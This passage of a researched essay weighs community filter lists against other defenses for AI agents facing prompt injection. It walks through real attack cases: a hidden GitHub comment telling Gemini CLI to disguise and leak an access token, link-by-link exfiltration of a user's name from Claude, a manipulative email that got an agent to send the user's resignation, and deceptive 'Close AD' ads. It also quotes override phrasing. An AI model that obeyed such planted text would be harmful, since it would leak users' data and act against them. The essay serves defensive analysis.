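The test was easier than real use in some ways, though. The researchers left out sites that used countermeasures against ad blockers, where a blocker's own code might matter most. They visited few obscure sites, which are more likely to need rarely used rules. They also measured how much the blockers caught at the time, but not how quickly each version could respond when an ad network changed its code. The experiment is good evidence that Manifest V3 didn't reduce ordinary blocking in 2025, but it doesn't settle whether blockers can still keep up with sites and ad networks determined to evade them.

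In June, *Chrome users are losing their best ad-blocker* (Gangwar, 2026) reported that Google was removing the last settings that let people run the old versions in Chrome. uBlock Origin released its final stable version for Chrome in August, the same month its volunteers gave up on Facebook's ads. Google's store was due to remove it on August 31, according to *Chrome's ad-blocking champion gets one last update before the curtain falls* (Keverenge, 2026). People who stay with Chrome can use uBlock Origin Lite, a version built for the new rules. Microsoft's Edge is also dropping the full version, but Firefox and Brave have promised to keep it, according to Windows Central's *Mozilla Firefox and Brave keep uBlock Origin alive*.

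### Who controls an agent's filter

The maker of an agent can have even more control than the maker of a browser. If the agent runs on a company's servers, users can't add an injection filter unless the company supports it. People who run their own agents can put a filter between the model and its tools.

Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a shared standard that Anthropic released in late 2024 and later gave to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. AI platform companies sit on the foundation's governing board, and user organizations have no formal role. Gamba and colleagues compare this with Manifest V3, where a technical decision also determined what users' software could do. They add that the protocol is still young enough to change. If its designers reserved a standard place for outside filters, users could choose a list without the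 agent maker's permission.

Email spam filtering is another precedent. Gamba and colleagues argue that it became much better for recipients, while outsiders lost most of their ability to challenge how it worked. An injection list run by a few large companies could likewise protect users well but leave an honest site with no way to correct a mistake.

### Who would pay for an injection list

Companies that make agents and browsers have a stronger reason to block injections than Google has to block ads. An agent that leaks a customer's files or sends money to a stranger damages its maker's reputation, and the maker earns nothing from the attack. Google already lets Firefox and Safari use its Safe Browsing list, so a large company can be willing to share a security list with its rivals.

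Cost shouldn't be a serious obstacle for a large AI company. Ten full-time editors at an illustrative $200,000 each would cost $2 million a year. Companies may be more reluctant to share what they find than to pay for editors, because the findings come from customers' private sessions and could help attackers. Each company might also prefer to use the others' reports and keep its own private.

Some companies may also doubt that the list is worth paying for. The programmer Simon Willison welcomed a major AI lab's conclusion that filtering injections isn't reliable enough to depend on. A lab that takes this view will probably spend more on limiting what its agents can do.

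Injected text that promotes something creates a conflict of interest that injected text meant to steal does not. Google sells advertising and makes both Chrome and the Gemini models. A company in that position would gain by blocking hidden promotion from sites that haven't paid and letting paid promotion reach the model. Acceptable Ads works in a similar way, except that people can see the ads it allows. If paid text only influenced an agent's recommendation, users might never know about it. Such companies could pay for an injection list and leave its policy to independent editors who publish every rule and exception, but they would have to give up control over a source of revenue.

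### Lists that already exist for agents

No shared list with EasyList's reach seems to exist for agents yet. Each of the address lists that security companies published in 2026 came from a single investigation.

Several small projects offer lists of phrases or patterns. One of them, PyPI's *Read-only scanner for prompt-injection and LLM anti-analysis text in files*, checks files before an agent opens them. According to its documentation, it looks only for known kinds of phrases and will miss encoded text, instructions in images and attacks aimed at particular models. The developers store the phrases in pieces and join them when the program runs, so that the scanner's own code doesn't contain working injections. EasyList never needed this precaution because listing an ad's address doesn't display the ad.

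AgentDyne, which runs a marketplace for agents, published a filter of 18 patterns in March 2026. Krishnan (2026), the company's chief technology officer, says in *Prompt Injection Is the XSS of AI* that the filter blocked 4,200 attacks in its first month. Some of those matches may have been harmless text. When Nakibly and Babo tried a much longer phrase list on GitHub, most of the matches were harmless.

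Project Awesome's *Prompt Injection*, a directory of tools and research, lists a scanner that matches patterns in 12 languages. The scanner comes with a filter that sits between an agent and tools using the Model Context Protocol, so people who run their own agents can already install one. But projects like this maintain their rules separately, so when a user reports a missed phrase to one, users of the others benefit only if their developers copy the fix.

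Volunteers have been quicker to organize against AI content they can see. Feedbagel's *Large Manually Curated Blocklist for Filtering AI-Generated Imagery from Search Results* describes a list of more than 1,000 sites that people can load into uBlock Origin to remove AI-generated pictures from their image searches. Anyone who finds such a picture in their results can tell that the list missed a site.

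## What one missed instruction costs and what a list can add to other defenses

When a filter list misses an ad or an AI-generated picture, the user usually loses a moment's attention. The harm is roughly proportional to the number of ads missed, so a list that removes 95 percent of ads gives about 95 percent of the benefit of a perfect one. Some ads carry malware, but such a list still works well for most people.

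A missed injection can do far more damage than a missed ad. Nakibly and Babo reproduce an issue that someone filed in July 2026 with Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. People saw an ordinary bug report about API keys, but a hidden comment contained instructions for the agent that looks for duplicate issues. The agent was supposed to copy the project's access token into a variable with a harmless-looking name and encode it so that GitHub wouldn't recognize and mask it in the logs. Any later step that printed the variable would then have leaked the token, even if a filter list had blocked 99 other attacks.

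Few known injections are this dangerous. Only 13 of the 15,387 injections in the web census tried to extract secrets, so a list could cover 99 percent of the injections and still miss all 13.

### The chance of at least one success

Suppose an agent encounters *n* pages that contain injections. With filter coverage *c* and compliance rate *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

chance of a success = 1 − (1 − (1 − *c*) × *p*)^*n*

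The table uses 100 injected pages and two compliance rates from the web tests described earlier: the overall average and the rate for small models reading plain text.

| Coverage | Chance of a success, *p* = 1.6% | Chance of a success, *p* = 8% |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 95% | 8% | 33% |
| 99% | 2% | 8% |

To bring the risk below 1 percent for the small models, the filter would need coverage of about 99.87 percent.

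Injected pages are so rare that one person's agent may never encounter 100 of them, but a company that runs agents for millions of people could reach that total in a day.

The formula assumes that the outcome on each page is independent of the others. With a filter list, it often isn't, because the list either catches every copy of a template or misses them all. If all 100 pages carry the same template and there is a 5 percent chance that the list has no rule for it, the risk for the small models is about 5 percent instead of 33 percent. But if the rule is missing, at least one attack is almost certain to succeed.

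Repeated attacks on a model aren't independent either. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 operating a system through the screen in February 2026, attacks without added safeguards in place succeeded 17.8 percent of the time on the first attempt and 78.6 percent by the 200th. Independent attempts would have reached 78.6 percent after about eight. Some targets were probably much harder to attack than others, in which case the formula exaggerates how quickly the risk grows.

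The formula can badly understate the risk from targeted attacks. Even a list that catches 95 percent of ordinary injections will miss every injection from an attacker who tests drafts on it first. If the model complies with 8 percent of the injections it reads, ten pages from such an attacker would have a 57 percent chance of at least one success.

### Separating the plan from the data

Some defenses assume that injections will reach a model and limit what they can make the agent do. CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, divides the agent's work between two models. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

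1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no outside content, and writes a short program containing the necessary tool calls.
2. A quarantined model processes outside content, for instance by summarizing it, but can't call tools.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and can check each tool call against security policies.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send Julie a summary of the job applicants in a database. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the records, has the quarantined model summarize them, and sends the result to Julie. An instruction hidden in a record can't make the program email anyone else, because the privileged model wrote it without seeing the records.

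The hidden instruction can still distort the summary, though. CaMeL offers little protection against a sentence that makes an agent recommend the wrong washing machine, because the attack doesn't need any new tool calls.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents, in which one agent assigns parts of a task to others. Averaged across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL and 0.2 percent with it. The attacks were not especially strong, since GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL.

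On a separate set of professional tasks, CaMeL reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. This is partly because the privileged model has to plan how to use a tool's results before any results exist.

The attacks that still worked passed from one agent to another. An agent would include untrusted text in its message to a second agent, which treated the whole message as its user's request. Sending instructions and data separately stopped these attacks but reduced task completion by another 3.2 points.

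CaMeL can also use more tokens than other systems that restrict agents' actions. In a comparison in *AgentSys* (2026), it used 6.09 million tokens, while Progent used 2.60 million and DRIFT used 2.37 million. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. A fake cookie notice could mislead the adapted agent even with extra checks.

Most defenses have traded safety against usefulness. *Environment Steering* (2026) compared nine of them on one model. Six, including CaMeL and two detectors, allowed few attacks but completed few tasks. The other three completed many tasks but were nearly as easy to attack as an agent with no defense. The paper's own system completed 61 percent of tasks with no successful attacks. When it blocks an action, it names the rule the action broke, so the agent can try another approach.

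That result comes from one benchmark, and some loss of usefulness may be unavoidable. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) concludes that arranging agents and tools better can recover only part of the loss.

### Labeling the untrusted parts of a page

A web page can combine a shop's own text with customers' reviews and other companies' ads, so a browser agent needs a way to tell them apart. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has users list the sites they trust, and those sites mark which parts of each page are untrustworthy and which are private.

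On a page selling earphones, the agent would see the product's name and price, with placeholders for a customer review and the user's saved card number. The agent can leave the review hidden and ask a quarantined model to process it. If the agent reveals the review to itself, it needs the user's approval for any later click or form submission on a trusted site.

The researchers tested SPIDES on 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They made the harsh assumption that an attacker could dictate the response of any model that read the attacker's text. No attack succeeded, and the five models completed 67.1 to 86.1 percent of the tasks. Under the same assumption, 53.2 to 73.2 percent of attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, a defense that checks only data transfers between sites. SPIDES required 1.84 user approvals per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard.

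SPIDES depends on websites to label their text. It treats unlabeled text on a trusted site as trustworthy, so an agent is exposed if a shop forgets to label its reviews.

A filter list could fill part of this gap. Volunteers already write rules that find ads by their class names, and they could use the same syntax to mark reviews as untrusted:

`shop.example##.customer-review`

An attacker couldn't evade this rule by rewording a review, because the shop would still put the text in the same box. The rule would stop working if the shop redesigned its pages, but the shop has no reason to evade it.

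Zverev and colleagues argue that only a site's operator can supply the labels. That seems right for private data, because an outsider may not know who is allowed to receive it. But any visitor can usually recognize customer reviews easily.

### Restricting sites and asking the user

Another way to limit the damage is to restrict which sites an agent can use. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that gives the agent one set of sites it may read and another where it may also click and type. A separate model, which doesn't see the pages' unfiltered content, decides which sites are relevant to the task. Another check compares each proposed action with the user's goal. The first version in Chrome tracked only the sites where the agent could both read and act.

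Restrictions like these can have loopholes. Willison (2026) describes one in Claude's tool for opening web pages, which accepted only addresses that came from the user, a search or a page it had already opened. The restriction was meant to keep attackers from getting Claude to put private information into a new address. Ayush Paul got around it with a site that had a separate link for each letter and instructions for Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. Claude revealed the user's name, city and employer to the site this way. The site used cloaking to show the instructions only to visitors that identified themselves as Claude. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links in pages it has opened.

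Isolating the agent from the user's accounts and files would prevent more kinds of harm. But as Lawrence points out on text/plain, an isolated agent can't book a restaurant table, order flowers and email a calendar reminder.

Many agents instead ask the user before doing anything important. In an Anthropic study that Willison discusses, 1,053 paid testers used a coding agent that asked for permission. Partway through, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of the testers refused it. The SPIDES paper assumes an ideal user who always recognizes an unsafe request, so the system would probably be less safe in practice.

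Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which software decides whether to allow each action. It would have blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands in the study. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models using auto mode.

Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans in August 2026. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that he said worked 80 percent of the time. It tricked the agent into unpacking an archive and running code that loaded a malicious file. The agent never mistook a web page's text for instructions, so this wasn't a classic prompt injection. In a few runs, the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the agent from doing so.

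### What developers and security officials expect

At the end of 2025, neither the UK's National Cyber Security Centre nor the main developers of browser agents described prompt injection as solved. David C of the Centre doubts that a complete fix is possible. He recommended fixed limits on what an agent can do, and said that a language model may be the wrong tool if the remaining risk is unacceptable. He also quoted a rule from an online discussion that a model reading someone's text should have only that person's privileges, so an agent reading a stranger's email would have no more access than the stranger.

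OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compared it to online scams. OpenAI had trained a model to look for attacks on its browser agent, hoping to find new methods before outsiders did. In one attack the model found, a malicious email made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI used these attacks to train a more resistant agent.

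Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, from November 2025, reported that an attacker allowed 100 attempts per test environment succeeded about 1 percent of the time. Anthropic still called this a "meaningful risk" and said no browser agent was immune.

The developers disagree somewhat about how useful input filters are. Anthropic scans all untrusted content with classifiers, and Chrome checks every page the agent sees, but both companies treat scanning as one layer among several. OpenAI is more skeptical. In *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), it says such filters usually miss the most developed attacks, which resemble attempts to manipulate a person more than obvious commands to ignore instructions. One example was an email that looked like routine correspondence about a company restructuring and asked for an employee's details. It worked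 in half of OpenAI's tests. To catch it, a filter would have to detect that the request was false, and the email alone may not contain enough information to show that.

By July 2026, results had improved considerably. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when it used auto mode, which in this test also scanned incoming content for instructions. Without the added protection, the success rate was 3.7 percent. The article doesn't separate the effect of scanning from that of the limits on actions, so the improvement isn't clear evidence for filtering. Even if the scenarios were a fair sample of real attacks, zero successes in 129 would be consistent with a true success rate as high as about 2.3 percent.

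### Whether a list is worth adding

A list can still add to these defenses because many attackers copy one another. If a model follows 1.6 percent of the injections it reads, a list that blocks 95 percent of injections cuts the chance that at least one succeeds across 100 injected pages from 80 to 8 percent. Matching text against a list also costs far less than running another large model. The savings matter most for small, fast models, which are more likely to follow injections and are often used because they are cheap.

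A list can also prevent harm that limits on an agent's actions don't address. An injection can distort a summary or ruin it with endless random text without making the agent call a tool. In the GitHub replay described earlier, removing hidden comments reduced the number of tasks Claude Opus 5.5 left unanswered, even though it had never obeyed an attack.

Matches against the list could also serve as a warning. David C recommends logging failed tool calls because attackers usually have to refine an attack over several tries. A log of blocked injections could similarly reveal that someone was testing a particular agent, unless the attacker had done all the testing on their own copy of the list.

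The main argument against a list is that people may trust it too much. Suppose a company adds a list that blocks 95 percent of the copied attacks that would otherwise succeed, then feels safe enough to raise its shopping agent's spending limit from $50 to $1,000. If each successful attack takes the full amount, the company's expected loss from copied attacks is the same as before. An attacker who has tested their text against the list still gets through and can now take 20 times as much.

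This is a reason not to relax other limits after adding a list, and it applies equally to trained detectors, which adaptive attacks also defeat. A company that keeps its spending limits, confirmations and access controls unchanged can add a list and lose only some computing time and any legitimate text the list removes by mistake. The list could sensibly open with David C's advice to distrust products that claim to "stop" prompt injection.

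### Injections delivered as ads

Existing ad-blocking lists may already stop injections delivered through ads. An attacker can buy an ad containing the injected text, and the advertising company then places it on sites the attacker doesn't control. *AdInject* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this attack with ads made only of text and a link. The ad claimed to be blocking content the agent needed and offered a link labeled "Close AD", which would take the agent to a page the attacker controlled.

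The experiment used 72 tasks on simulated websites. When agents received both a screenshot and a text description of the page, GPT-4o clicked the ad in 93.5 percent of tasks and Claude 3.7 in 66.7 percent. Neither model clicked an ordinary coffee ad or an ad with a "system instruction override" that told the agent to disregard its previous instructions.

A phrase list would have blocked the override ad, which didn't work, and probably missed the polite one, which did.

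Warning the model didn't help much. GPT-4o still clicked more than 92 percent of the time after a general instruction to avoid ads. A specific warning about the "Close AD" button, placed next to the user's request, reduced the rate to 56.9 percent.

The study measured clicks, so it doesn't show how often an attacker could go on to steal anything. Newer models would probably resist these ads better. The researchers inserted the ads into the browser with their own software and didn't test whether a real advertising company would accept them.

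They didn't test an ad blocker either, but a network rule that blocks the advertising company's address should work however the ad is worded. In the AutoFR tests described earlier, EasyList blocked 87 percent of ads on popular sites. If it blocked malicious ads at the same rate, Claude 3.7 would click about 9 of every 100 instead of 67.

Rewording an injection in an ad doesn't help the attacker get past a rule that blocks the ad's address. The ad would have to come from an unlisted address or from the visited site itself, and the advertising company usually controls where it comes from. An ad blocker would not stop an injection in a review or an email.

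By default, Adblock Plus allows Acceptable Ads exceptions, which might let through a text ad like AdInject's. GPT-4o clicked the sidebar version of that ad in 81 percent of tasks and the banner version in 77 percent, so an agent's blocker should have these exceptions turned off. Some sites also lock their pages when they detect a blocker, which could keep the agent from finishing its task.

Browser makers can achieve much the same result without a filter list. In Chrome's full design, the agent doesn't receive frames from sites unrelated to its task, and Parker gives banner ads as an example of such frames. People using Chrome would still see the ads, so Google could protect its agent without giving up the revenue from showing them.
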